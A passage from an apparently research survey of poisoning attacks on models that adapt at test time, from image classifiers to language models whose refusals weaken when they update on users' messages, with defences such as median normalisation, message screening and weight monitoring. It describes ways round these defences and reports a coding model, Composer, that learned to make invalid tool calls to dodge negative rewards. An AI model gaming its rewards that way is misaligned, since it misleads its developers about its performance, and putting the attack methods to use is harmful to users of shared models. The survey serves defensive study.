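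| Method | CIFAR10-C, no attack | Balanced low-entropy | High-entropy | CIFAR100-C, no attack | Balanced low-entropy | High-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72% | 54.07% | 73.86% | 60.25% | 73.93% | 92.08% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 51.99% | 72.40% | 47.12% | 76.71% | 91.72% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% | 29.73% | 32.20% | 47.30% | 37.86% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 34.00% | 18.67% | 31.93% | 34.58% | 33.85% |
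| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% | 24.56% | 31.62% | 43.25% | 56.09% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.12% | 17.54% | 32.13% | 32.81% | 32.50% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 19.06% | 17.00% | 29.11% | 32.27% | 31.48% |

On CIFAR10-C, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error by 54 points, but neither attack raised the error of CoTTA or ROID above about 19%. Both limit how much recent inputs can change the model. Concentrating the poison in a short period raised the highest error to only about 21% for CoTTA and 20% for ROID.

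These results are also evidence against the idea that updating fewer parameters makes a model safer. CoTTA trains every parameter and TTAC trains the whole feature extractor, yet both resisted the attacks much better than TENT and RPL, which train only affine parameters.

For most of the methods tested, adapting under attack still gave lower error than leaving the model frozen. On CIFAR10-C, the errors of TTAC, SAR, CoTTA and ROID stayed well below the frozen model's 43.81%, while EATA did slightly worse than the frozen model, and TENT and RPL did much worse. On ImageNet-C, all four methods tested stayed below the frozen model's 82.08% under every attack. Even TENT's error reached only 78.03%.

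CoTTA and ROID were less resistant on ImageNet-C. Ordinary adversarial examples harmed them most, raising CoTTA's error from 63.02% to 68.83% and ROID's from 53.42% to 59.89%. When the poison was concentrated, CoTTA's error rose from 62.51% to 72.39%. Nguyen and Nguyen also tested a targeted attack against a defence based on CoTTA's weight averaging, and raised its success rate from about 13% to about 41% by adding simple image changes such as blurring and cropping.

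I am therefore cautious about calling any of these methods robust. Rifat and colleagues designed their label-free attack after an older one proved weak without labels, and they also warn of "a false sense of robustness".

### What a fair comparison would need

Su and colleagues' benchmark tests transfer in only one direction. It feeds training-time poisons to adapting models, but does not train new models on its test-time poisons, the high-entropy and balanced low-entropy images. The low-entropy attack resembles adversarial poisoning, so some test-time poisons might also spoil a training set if the images kept their original labels, though feature regularisation could change that.

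The benchmark also can't show which setting requires less effort from the attacker. Unlearnable examples did more damage at test time, but the limit on pixel changes was also almost ten times as high. They raised TENT's error by almost 13 points when they made up half of the stream, while a conventionally trained model lost about 3 points of accuracy when they made up 60% of its training set. A fair comparison would use the same network, limit on pixel changes and number of poisoned images in both settings.

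How a poison is prepared also matters. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial noise tailored to each image did not stop a network from learning, while Fowl and colleagues used the same general approach to produce the strongest poison in their comparison. Both limited the noise to 8/255 per pixel. One difference is that Huang and colleagues adjusted each image in 20 steps and Fowl and colleagues in 250. Su and colleagues used 40 steps for every attack, which treats the attacks equally but may not show each at its strongest.

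Their own attack had a similar problem when Nguyen and Nguyen tried it in a trigger-based setting. On CIFAR-10-C, the original attack succeeded less than 9% of the time, but it succeeded between 23% and 61% of the time after Nguyen and Nguyen adapted it to that setting. A training-time poison might improve as much if someone redesigned it for models that adapt at test time.

Another limitation is that both training-time poisons in the benchmark are meant to ruin a model's general accuracy, and they work best when they cover all the data. The benchmark leaves out backdoors that succeed with a tiny share of poisoned data, many of which need control over labels that a test-time attacker doesn't have. The models are also small image classifiers, with at most a few tens of millions of parameters, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

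## What a defender can do while the model keeps adapting

A developer who suspects that a training set contains poison has time to search the whole dataset, delete suspicious examples, retrain, and compare the new model with the old one on labelled data before releasing it. An adapting service has to decide what to learn from each input as it arrives, without being given the correct answer. But the service has a saved copy of the model from before the attack, while a developer whose data contained poison from the start may have no clean model to go back to.

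Park and colleagues explain why two established defences for training sets don't carry over to test-time adaptation. One removes examples with unusually high losses, which requires labels and enough data to know what is usual, and a batch of 200 unlabelled images provides neither. The other, adversarial training, makes a model more robust by training it on altered examples. An operator who has only a finished model can't do this, though its developer could have before release.

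### Cleaning the inputs

The simplest defence is to process each image in a way that might destroy the attacker's alterations. Cong and colleagues tried three versions on a ResNet-18 that adapts with TTT, sending it 100 poisoned images and measuring its accuracy on foggy images. One version reduced the number of levels each colour value can take, another compressed the images as JPEGs, and the third resized them at random and padded the edges with black. They also processed the benign images used to measure accuracy, because a service can't tell which images are poisoned.

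None of the methods tested stopped accuracy from falling as poisoned images arrived. Heavier JPEG compression made accuracy worse, probably because it also removed detail the model needed.

The attacker did not need to know about any of these defences to get past them, and the size of the alterations helps explain why. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker could change each one by up to 32. Reducing the values to 4 bits leaves 16 levels about 17 apart, so a change of 32 survives as roughly two levels. Reducing them to 2 bits leaves four levels 85 apart, which erases many changes but increases any change that crosses a boundary to 85. The poison is also likely to survive random resizing, because the attacker already resizes images at random while preparing it.

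Nguyen and Nguyen's attack forces a chosen answer on images that carry a marker, known as a backdoor trigger. They tested a defence that tries to remove these triggers, and it lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C from 79–93% to 51–66%. The trigger in this test was a visible patch in each corner. The attack also succeeded at least 80% of the time with a trigger that slightly warps the whole image. That trigger should be harder to find and remove, but they don't report testing the defence against it. They also don't report how much the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

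### Hardening the model before deployment

Cong and colleagues tested four defences against their attack, and only adversarial training stopped it. They trained the two-branch network on ordinary images and images from their own poison generator. Afterwards, 100 poisoned images no longer reduced its accuracy on foggy images.

Each epoch took about 13 times as long as normal, even with a shortened version of the generator, and the model became somewhat less accurate. The paper considers the method unrealistic for larger models. That may be why its introduction says that none of the four defences is effective, which understates this result.

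The test also favoured the defender, because the developer trained the model on the same kind of poison that the attacker later sent. Wu and colleagues gave the attacker a better chance by testing two publicly available ResNet-50 networks that other researchers had hardened by adversarial training, and letting the attacker prepare malicious images on the hardened network itself. With eight malicious images in a batch of 200, hardening cut the targeted attack's success rate on ImageNet-C by about 80%. With 32, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Ten images had been enough for near-certain success on an ordinary ResNet-50, so hardening increased the number of images the attacker needed but did not prevent the attack.

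The hardened networks still benefited from adaptation, since recomputing the normalisation statistics made them considerably more accurate on corrupted images.

Wu and colleagues ran most of their defence tests on TeBN, which trains no weights. Their attack does not account for weight updates, so a method that makes them could have disrupted the attack by accident and given "a false sense of robustness".

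### Mixing in statistics from training

An attacker can influence the mean and variance of a test batch, but not the ones left over from training. Wu and colleagues therefore combine the two:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s^2$ come from training, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ come from the test batch, and $\tau$ sets the balance. On ImageNet-C, raising $\tau$ made the attack less successful, and accuracy on corrupted images began to suffer only above 0.6. At that setting, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 shift the mean only as far as eight would without the defence. Their success rate against the hardened networks fell to about 20%.

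Wu and colleagues also tried using only training statistics in the last few layers, where malicious images disturb the statistics most. Doing this in 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2%. The best combination of the two defences lowered the attack's success rate by about 50% for an ordinary network and about 40% for a hardened one, with negligible loss of accuracy. They acknowledge that an attacker could still succeed by sending more malicious images.

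### Replacing the mean with the median

Park and colleagues' method, MedBN, replaces the mean of each batch with its median, the middle value when the values are sorted. Suppose four users' images produce the values 1, 2, 2 and 3 at one point in the network, and the attacker's image produces 10. The mean is 3.6 and the median is 2. If the attacker's value is 1,000 instead, the mean rises to 201.6 but the median is still 2.

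Their proof is that if fewer than half of the values are malicious, there are too few to fill either half of the ordered list. The middle value therefore can't lie above the largest benign value or below the smallest.

Within that range, the attacker can still move the median. If 20% of the values are malicious and all are very high, 62.5% of the benign values fall below the median. If the benign values follow a bell curve, that is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations. With 40% malicious values, the shift is nearly one standard deviation.

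The median protects only the centre. MedBN also has to divide by a measure of spread, and for this it uses the average squared distance from the median $\eta$:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(z_i - \eta)^2 = \sigma^2 + (\mu - \eta)^2.$$

Expanding the square gives the second form, which shows that this measure is never smaller than the ordinary variance $\sigma^2$, so one extreme value can inflate it without limit. In the example with 1,000, $\rho$ is about 446, so normalization still squeezes the four users' values together, as it does with an ordinary mean. Park and colleagues also tried a median-based measure of spread, which gave a strong defense, but accuracy dropped substantially.

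The comparison of these approaches used images with the most severe corruption. Each batch of 200 contained 40 malicious images for the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 for ImageNet-C. The attacker knew the model, the defence, the other images in the batch and their labels. The comparison includes a running average in which each new batch counts for 20%. Each table cell gives the targeted attack's success rate, then the error on benign images under the untargeted attack.

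| Statistics used | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean (TeBN) | 83.91% / 31.02% | 91.78% / 59.80% | 97.78% / 81.46% |
| Wu and colleagues' blend | 33.91% / 27.96% | 16.62% / 55.43% | 32.18% / 77.28% |
| Running average | 18.18% / 21.65% | 8.71% / 46.89% | 11.02% / 73.21% |
| Batch median (MedBN) | 19.16% / 22.34% | 2.80% / 48.55% | 0.36% / 69.74% |
| Median with running average | 8.67% / 17.77% | 1.60% / 43.35% | 0.27% / 70.22% |

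Without an attack, switching TeBN from the mean to the median raised its error from 14.92% to 15.19% on CIFAR10-C, from 40.08% to 40.77% on CIFAR100-C and from 66.62% to 69.55% on ImageNet-C. These increases are small compared with the drop in targeted attack success. The blend was much less effective against the untargeted attack than against the targeted one.

The plain running average did about as well as the median on CIFAR10-C, although its designers did not intend it as a defence. It works like Wu and colleagues' blend, except that the trusted part comes from recent batches instead of training. The earlier batches in this test were all benign. When Park and colleagues poisoned every batch, the untargeted error with a running average rose from 21.65% to 28.79%. Some of that increase probably comes from the change of set-up, as it did for TENT.

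### Whether the median's protection is real

Attackers usually find poisons by following gradients, but a median's gradient is zero for almost every input, because a small change to any value except the middle one leaves the median unchanged. A defence like this can make the attacker's search fail even though effective poisons exist, a problem known as gradient masking.

Nguyen and Nguyen got around MedBN by preparing their poison on the original model with ordinary normalisation, then sending it to a service that used MedBN. The defence gave very little protection. On CIFAR-10-C, across five adaptation methods and two kinds of marker, the attack succeeded between 72% and 84% of the time, compared with 79% to 96% without MedBN.

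However, their attacker supplied half of every batch, and Park and colleagues' guarantee holds only when less than half is malicious. The result shows that MedBN fails under a very heavy attack, but not how it would do against the same kind of poison when that poison makes up only 10% or 20% of each batch.

Park and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to evade the median by adding a penalty that keeps the median of the malicious values close to that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.47% of the time, compared with 18.36% for their standard attack. But the penalty also cut the success rate against ordinary normalisation from 72.36% to 31.87%, so it mostly weakened the attack. It would be more useful to test MedBN on poisons prepared with ordinary normalisation, while varying the attacker's share of the batch.

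### Choosing which inputs to learn from

Filters such as EATA's, which skip uncertain inputs, make sense for noisy images and also remove one kind of poison.

Filtering out high-entropy images lets through malicious images that the model classifies confidently. Park and colleagues found that most of their malicious images had low entropy. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained afterwards, for both filters they tested. Nguyen and Nguyen's malicious images had lower entropy than benign ones. With a wave pattern as the marker, their attack on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 90.21% of the time against EATA and 95.90% against SAR, which both filter, and 89.59% against TENT, which does not.

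A filter of this kind also acts too late to protect the batch statistics. The service has to run an image through the network to measure the model's confidence, and by then the image has already affected how the other images in the batch are normalised.

Park and colleagues examined another safeguard, which steers the model towards parameters where small changes have little effect. SAR and a method called SoTTA both use it. The safeguard is meant for inputs that produce large, noisy gradients, but the researchers' malicious images produced small gradients, so it offered little protection.

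### Making each update count for less

CoTTA and ROID, the two methods that held up best on the CIFAR benchmarks, were not designed to stop poisoning. Su and colleagues looked for the reason by adding parts of such methods one at a time to plain entropy minimisation, which is what TENT does. They tested four parts:

- An entropy threshold lets the model train only on predictions with entropy below $0.05 \log K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. With ten classes, the model has to be about 98% sure.
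- Augmentation makes altered copies of each image and trains the model to give consistent answers for the original and the copies.
- Weight averaging keeps a slowly changing copy of the model, which supplies the training targets. Each update moves this copy only 0.1% of the way towards the current weights.
- Random restoration resets each weight to its original value with a probability of 1% at every step.

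The table gives the error on benign CIFAR10-C images under the two attacks, with half the stream poisoned. The frozen model's error is 43.81%.

| Defences | Balanced low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Threshold | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.01% | 20.05% |
| Threshold, augmentation and averaging | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| All four | 20.41% | 20.30% |
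| Random restoration only | 29.68% | 50.68% |

With the first three defences in place, the error under attack was about the same as TENT's error when not attacked. The threshold accounted for most of the improvement against the high-entropy attack, and augmentation accounted for most of it against the low-entropy attack. Averaging added little, but Su and colleagues introduced it after the other two had removed most of the damage, so the table doesn't show how much it would achieve alone.

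Random restoration helped on its own but added nothing to the other three. At 1% per step, about half of the weights return to their original values within 69 steps, which limits how long both damage and useful adaptation can build up.

Averaging protects best against short attacks. If an attack pushes the current weights to a bad setting and holds them there for 40 updates, the averaged copy moves only about 4% of the way to that setting. After 693 updates, it has moved halfway.

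Augmentation probably complements this. Random changes to an image partly disrupt an attacker's alterations, which depend on exact pixel values, so the resulting updates point in less consistent directions and tend to cancel out in the average. Benign images of the same class should still produce updates in similar directions. ROID also gives less weight to inputs from classes that the model is predicting too often, which weakens any attack that causes many images to be classified as one class.

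Su and colleagues report these combinations only under attack, so their table doesn't show how each part affects accuracy without one. Results for the complete methods suggest that the defenses can leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. Without an attack, CoTTA and ROID both had lower error than TENT on CIFAR10-C. This is plausible, because a model that trains on its own predictions needs protection from its own mistakes even when no one is attacking it. The main drawback is the extra computing, since the service has to run the altered copies through the network and maintain a second set of weights.

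Neither of Su and colleagues' objectives is designed to survive augmentation or averaging. Nguyen and Nguyen came closer to testing an attacker who knows about the defence. They blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, which roughly tripled their success rate against CoTTA. They suggest that these changes made the attack's effect on the model more consistent, so it accumulated in the average instead of cancelling out. They did not optimise the attack against averaging, so an attacker who did might do better still.

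Augmentation can also backfire, as it did against Hoang and colleagues' attack with unaltered images. A defender would therefore want more augmentation against altered pixels than against repeated mistakes.

### Going back to a saved model

An adapting service can undo lasting damage immediately by restoring its original parameters. Episodic adaptation does this after every answer, but the model then gains less accuracy from adapting. In Cong and colleagues' tests of TTT under fog, the frozen ResNet-18 classified 71.40% of images correctly. Adapting to each image and then discarding the update raised this to 73.93%, while a model that had kept its updates from 1,000 earlier foggy images reached 81.90%. By these figures, resetting after every answer would give up about eight points of accuracy, roughly three-quarters of the benefit of adapting.

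The reset interval is hard to choose because TTT gains accuracy slowly from benign images and loses it quickly to poisoned ones. Fifty benign images raised accuracy under fog by 1.24 points, far less than 50 poisoned images can lower it. Resetting every 50 images would lose most of the benefit of adapting, while resetting every 1,000 would give an attacker plenty of time to do damage.

Resetting the model only when an alarm goes off avoids this trade-off if the alarm is reliable. But the label-free alarms described earlier can miss poison that keeps the mix of predicted classes normal. An attacker who learned to set off the alarm could also force repeated resets and keep the service close to its unadapted accuracy.

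Rolling back to a recent version preserves more of what the model has learned, but the operator has to know when the attack began. Cong and colleagues' poisons also lowered accuracy on clean photographs, so an operator who regularly tested saved versions on a small labelled set of such photographs could look for the last version from before the drop. This check would probably miss Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, which affects only images with the marker.

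A reset can make the next attack easier. It returns the service to its initial weights, which may be public, and an attacker can prepare poison on those weights. In Park and colleagues' tests of TENT with ordinary normalisation, a targeted attack succeeded 53.73% of the time when prepared on the initial weights and 72.36% of the time when prepared on the current weights. Frequent resets would remove that gap by keeping the current weights close to the initial ones. For DUA, a full reset would also restore the large early steps that make a new model easy to poison, so an operator should restore the old statistics but keep the step size small.

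Resetting the model does not protect users whose inputs share a batch with the attacker's, which is why TeBN is so easy to attack even though it keeps nothing between batches. To prevent this, a service could process each customer's inputs separately and keep a separate set of adapted parameters for each customer. These sets take little storage when the method trains only scales and shifts. However, each set would have fewer inputs to learn from, and a customer who sends one image at a time could not fill a batch. Separation also would not protect a customer whose own inputs come from places an attacker can reach, such as a public upload form.

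## Language models that update on what users type

Most research on test-time poisoning concerns image classifiers, which lose accuracy when an attack succeeds. An attack on an adapting language model can also make it stop refusing harmful requests. Developers train chat models to refuse these requests, but that behaviour depends on the same weights that later updates change.

Researchers have tried to poison language models under two update rules. One trains the model to predict the text it receives, and the other rewards the model when its answers agree with each other.

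### Learning to predict the message

A language model gives a probability to each token in a text, based on the tokens before it. Perplexity summarises how badly it predicted the whole text:

$$P(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, lower the perplexity of incoming text by training a low-rank adapter. Their method, TLM, gives each input the weight

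$$S(x) = \lambda\,\frac{P(x)}{P_0} \ \text{ if } P(x) > P_0, \qquad S(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise},$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $P_0 = e^3$, or about 20. The service skips text that the model already predicts well, and an input with a perplexity of 200 gets ten times the weight of one just above 20. EATA, the image method that ignores uncertain inputs, does roughly the opposite. Hu and colleagues chose their rule because surprising text improved the model most in their tests, but it also gives more weight to an attacker who sends unusual text.

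Predicting a question better doesn't obviously help a model answer it. Hu and colleagues argue that one small step on the question $x$ changes the log-probability of an answer $y$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(x),\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big\rangle,$$

where $P_\theta(x)$ and $P_\theta(y \mid x)$ are probabilities, not perplexities. This is the same kind of alignment between gradients that Sun and colleagues used to explain test-time training on rotated images. On Llama-3.1-8B, the product was zero or positive in 98.75% of 400 batches of questions with their correct answers. Nothing in the formula requires $y$ to be a good answer, though. If $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a detailed reply to it, the same step could make that reply more likely.

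The method works fairly well on ordinary questions. Llama-3-8B's score on geography questions, which measures overlap with reference answers, rose from 0.245 to 0.321. The score reached 0.279 in an online version that updated once every 100 inputs. TENT's entropy rule lowered it to 0.078, so a rule that works for image classifiers can badly degrade a language model even without an attacker.

### Rewarding the most common answer

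Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning for problems with short final answers, such as those in maths competitions. The model writes 64 responses to each question. The service takes the most common final answer, $y^*$, as a pseudo-label and trains the model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(y, y^*)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's distribution over responses, and the reward $r$ is 1 if the final answer in $y$ matches $y^*$ and 0 if it doesn't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model trained on those same problems for 80 episodes, so this was far from a single pass.

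Majority voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. When a wrong answer is more common, the updates reinforce it. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. With 64 samples, the wrong answer wins the vote about three times in four. Each win makes it more common, and once its share reaches 65%, it wins the vote about 99% of the time, so the service almost never rewards the right answer.

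*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked the maths problems that Llama-3.2-3B ended up getting wrong. The correct answer won the majority vote in nearly 58% of early steps but in almost none by the last third of training, and such problems rarely recovered. The effect was weaker in stronger models. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no formal account of when these pseudo-labels can be trusted.

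### Who shares the updated model

An attacker can harm other users only if the service answers them with weights that the attacker's messages have changed. Hu et al. and Zuo et al. each adapt one model to a set of questions, but don't say which customers would share that model. A service could use the same update rule and keep the updated weights for a single request, a conversation, a company or all users.

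| Who shares the updated weights | Example | Whose answers an attacker's message can change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody beyond one request | Weights that the service resets after each answer | The attacker's |
| One session | An adapter that the service deletes when the conversation ends | The attacker's |
| One organisation | A model trained on a company's shared files | Colleagues' |
| All users | One model that learns from all customers | Everyone's |

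Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that even updates lasting for a single request can weaken a model's refusals. They also noted that no company yet offered a dedicated interface for test-time training.

Composer, a programming model made by Cursor, is the clearest case of a deployed product that learns from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle, which Cursor announced in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, and everyone who uses that version gets the same weights.

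This falls somewhere between training and test-time adaptation. Cursor decides when to update and can reject a bad version, but the data comes from people using the product. One person's messages would make up a tiny part of each update. A flaw in the rewards could still have a large effect, and this happened to Cursor without an attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

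Other products learn from a whole organisation's information. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure* describes Engram, a company that trains models on customer-specific information for use in shared workspaces. Kleiner Perkins (2026), an investor, says that the product learns from an organisation's material ahead of time. If so, an attacker would probably find it easier to poison the model through a file in the workspace than through a question to the model.

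No company appears to offer a public chat service that updates its weights after each message. Many chatbots retain information from earlier conversations, but they can do this without changing the weights, by storing text and adding it to later prompts. Commercial interest in learning after deployment may be growing. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) reports on a transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, calls such learning central to the company's research. DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript.

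Gwern (2025), in *Guardian Angels*, proposes giving each user their own continually updated model, partly for security. As with separate parameters for each customer, the protection weakens if the model also learns from text that other people wrote, such as emails.

### Harmful prompts among maths questions

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model learns from both ordinary and harmful prompts. They applied TTRL to five small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The ordinary prompts were questions from the AMC, an American maths competition. For every 100 of these questions they added 60 harmful prompts, so harmful prompts made up 37.5% of the mixture. Each mixture took its harmful prompts from one of three public collections.

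Training on maths alone had little effect on most models' refusals. When the mixture included harmful prompts, the models usually refused more. The share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, stayed the same in one and rose in one. It rose from 82% to 94% for Qwen-1.5B, on the collection that was already the most effective against that model.

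Khattar and colleagues conclude that the updates amplify whatever the model already does. That fits most of the results, but the updates removed Qwen-0.5B's most common behaviour on one collection of prompts, where its rate of harmful answers fell from 74% to zero.

Their explanation of how the vote works accounts for this better than the general conclusion does. TTRL takes the last token of each response as its label. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Suppose 30% of the responses are refusals that end the same way, and the rest are split equally among ten other endings. Among 64 responses, the refusal label gets about 19 votes and each of the others gets four or five. Refusal wins, although the model complied more than twice as often as it refused. The updates therefore reinforce the behaviour with the most uniform endings, which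 may not be the most common behaviour.

In all 15 combinations, the harmful prompts left the model worse at maths than it would have been without them, so the attack did damage even when the model refused more harmful requests. The table gives accuracy on the AMC questions.

| Model | Before updates | After updates on maths alone | After updates with harmful prompts (range over three collections) |
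|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% |
| Llama-1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% |
| Llama-3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% |
| Llama-8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% |

The Qwen models kept some of the benefit of adapting, but Llama-3B lost all of it and in the worst case finished at 18.1%, below where it started. In the training logs, the models had begun to reuse stock phrases whatever the question was, and Llama-1B often gave the answer 0, which may explain the losses. When the vote rewards uniform responses to one kind of prompt, those responses can spread to other kinds.

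Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed training for 350 steps instead of 250 so that the models would see a similar amount of maths. An exact match at this mixture would have taken 400 steps, so a small part of the loss may come from less maths training.

The prompts may not need to be harmful. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 harmless instructions instead, accuracy ended about 5 points lower on average than after training on maths alone, compared with 6 to 7 points for the harmful collections. Most of the loss in maths accuracy therefore seems to come from applying the voting rule to prompts that don't have a short answer. The harmless instructions also made all five models more likely to answer harmful prompts, by 2 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models were learning to follow instructions in general.

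An attacker can do more damage with prompts designed for this update rule. Such prompts raised Llama-8B's rate of harmful answers on a separate collection from about 1% to 45% and reduced its maths accuracy to 3.3%. When the prompts were based on another collection, however, the rise in harmful answers had disappeared by the end of training.

### The same conversation with updates on and off

Khattar and colleagues changed what the model learned from, whereas *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the users' messages identical and changed only whether the model learned from them. This control is useful because a conversation can gradually make a model less likely to refuse even when its weights never change.

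Their simulated chat service uses TLM's update rule. After each reply, it takes one update step on the user's latest message, never on its own reply, and it keeps the adapter until the session ends. The attacker has only an ordinary user's access. Each of the 100 test conversations had 12 user messages, the last of which was a harmful request. The model could learn from the first 11 messages but not from the request.

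Another language model judged whether the final reply complied with the request. Its judgments matched human labels on 96% of 200 replies, and all eight errors were harmless replies labeled harmful. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, first with one reply generated by always choosing the most probable next token, then with ten randomly sampled replies, at least one of which had to succeed.

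| Model | One reply, updates off | One reply, updates on | Any of ten, updates off | Any of ten, updates on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 72% | 67% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50% | 63% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 31% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13% | 23% | 19% | 43% |

On average, updating the weights raised unsafe compliance by 13 points with one reply and by about 22 points with ten. For the two Qwen models, the conversation itself accounted for most of the compliance, since at least half of the requests succeeded with the weights frozen. Updates made a larger relative difference to Llama and Gemma, which had mostly resisted the requests without them.

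Feng and colleagues then let the model answer the same messages but learn from other text: harmless text on the same topic, harmful text on another topic, or unrelated harmless text. Averaged over the four models, success with one reply stayed within 3 points of its level with updates off. With ten replies, harmful text on another topic still added 4.5 points, but the other two added nothing. The rise therefore required the model to learn from text close to the harmful request in both topic and intent, not just to update its weights.

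The changed weights also had an effect without the conversation. When Qwen3-8B received only the final request, it complied 1% of the time with its original weights, 8% with the adapter from the matching session, and 2.1% with an adapter from a session about a different request. The damage was mostly limited to the request the session was about, so a service that shared one adapter among all users might spread less of it than the main results suggest, though Feng and colleagues did not test that case.

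Two other published types of multi-turn attack, which avoid openly harmful messages until the end, were no more successful overall with updates on, and were clearly less successful against some models.

Feng and colleagues also report that raising TLM's log-perplexity threshold from 0 to 3 changed attack success by at most 4 points. This is weak evidence about whether filtering by perplexity could help, because at most 2% of the attack messages fell below the higher threshold. The change divided the weight of each remaining message by about 20, but their optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels a constant factor by rescaling its steps.

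### Screening messages and monitoring weights

An operator can check a message before the model learns from it, or check the model afterwards. Feng and colleagues tested both approaches, and only the first worked. They ran each user message through Qwen3Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged all 100 attack conversations before the final request, on average between the sixth and seventh messages.

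They don't report how often the screen would flag harmless conversations. This matters because a screen that flagged everything would also catch every attack. An attacker who knew about the screen might write messages to get past it, but the tests with other text suggest that messages harmless enough to pass may no longer teach the model what the attacker wants.

When a message is flagged, the service could continue the conversation, either answering the message or refusing it, but not learn from it. After a false alarm, the model would miss only one update, so the operator could use a stricter screen.

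The detector that failed looks for changes in the weights. It was designed for updates that last for one request. The operator keeps 100 harmful prompts, each with the text of a harmful reply, and measures how far the perplexity of each reply falls after an update. If $D_i$ is the fall for pair $i$, the detector calculates

$$d = \frac{\text{mean of the } D_i}{\text{standard deviation of the } D_i}$$

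and raises an alarm when $d$ exceeds a threshold. At the published threshold for Qwen3-8B, it flagged none of the 100 attack sessions, 73 of which had succeeded. Checking each update separately was no better. That version flagged 80% of attack sessions and 81% of ordinary conversations.

The detector failed because it checks whether a model has become more likely to produce harmful text in general, and these updates mostly affected one request. To detect such an update, an operator would need to test prompts close to the one the attacker will send.

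Khattar and colleagues tried a filter for TTRL that gives no reward unless the winning label is a number. On Qwen-0.5B, the filter prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of accuracy when the mixture included ordinary harmful prompts. It failed against the prompts designed for the update rule, because responses to those still produced a numeric label. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking answers with an outside tool before rewarding them, which can correct a popular wrong answer. This should help with maths, but a correct calculation doesn't show that the rest of a response is safe.

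Screening for harmful text also can't stop harmless text from weakening refusals, which happened in Khattar and colleagues' experiment. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats a similar weakening after ordinary fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting, and adapts methods from continual learning to prevent it. An operator could try the same methods on a model that updates during use, or regularly test its refusals and restore an earlier adapter when they weaken.

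### The five differences in language models

Cong and colleagues drew up their list with image classifiers in mind, and some of it doesn't carry over to language models.

The attacker still cannot access the original training data, but needs it even less than before. A user's message contains both the input and the tokens the model learns to predict, so the attacker regains some of the control over labels that an image attacker lacks. This control is incomplete because Feng and colleagues' service never trains on replies. With a product such as Composer, test-time poisoning becomes harder to distinguish from training-time poisoning, because what users do becomes training data within hours.

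In a live chat, TLM updates on each prompt once, and at most 11 steps were enough to change the outcome. Researchers have tested TTRL with repeated passes over the same prompts. Khattar and colleagues' models processed eight prompts per step for 350 steps, or about 21 passes over a mixture of roughly 133 prompts.

Benign inputs hinder the attacker only when other users share the weights. In a private session, the attacker writes every message, so nothing dilutes the poison, but nobody else receives the altered answers. When a model learns from all its users, the poison can affect all of them, but it is diluted by their data. Khattar and colleagues' harmful prompts made up more than a third of the mixture, a share that would be very hard to reach in a popular product. Under majority voting, later benign inputs may not repair the damage, because a correct answer rarely recovers once it has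 lost the vote.

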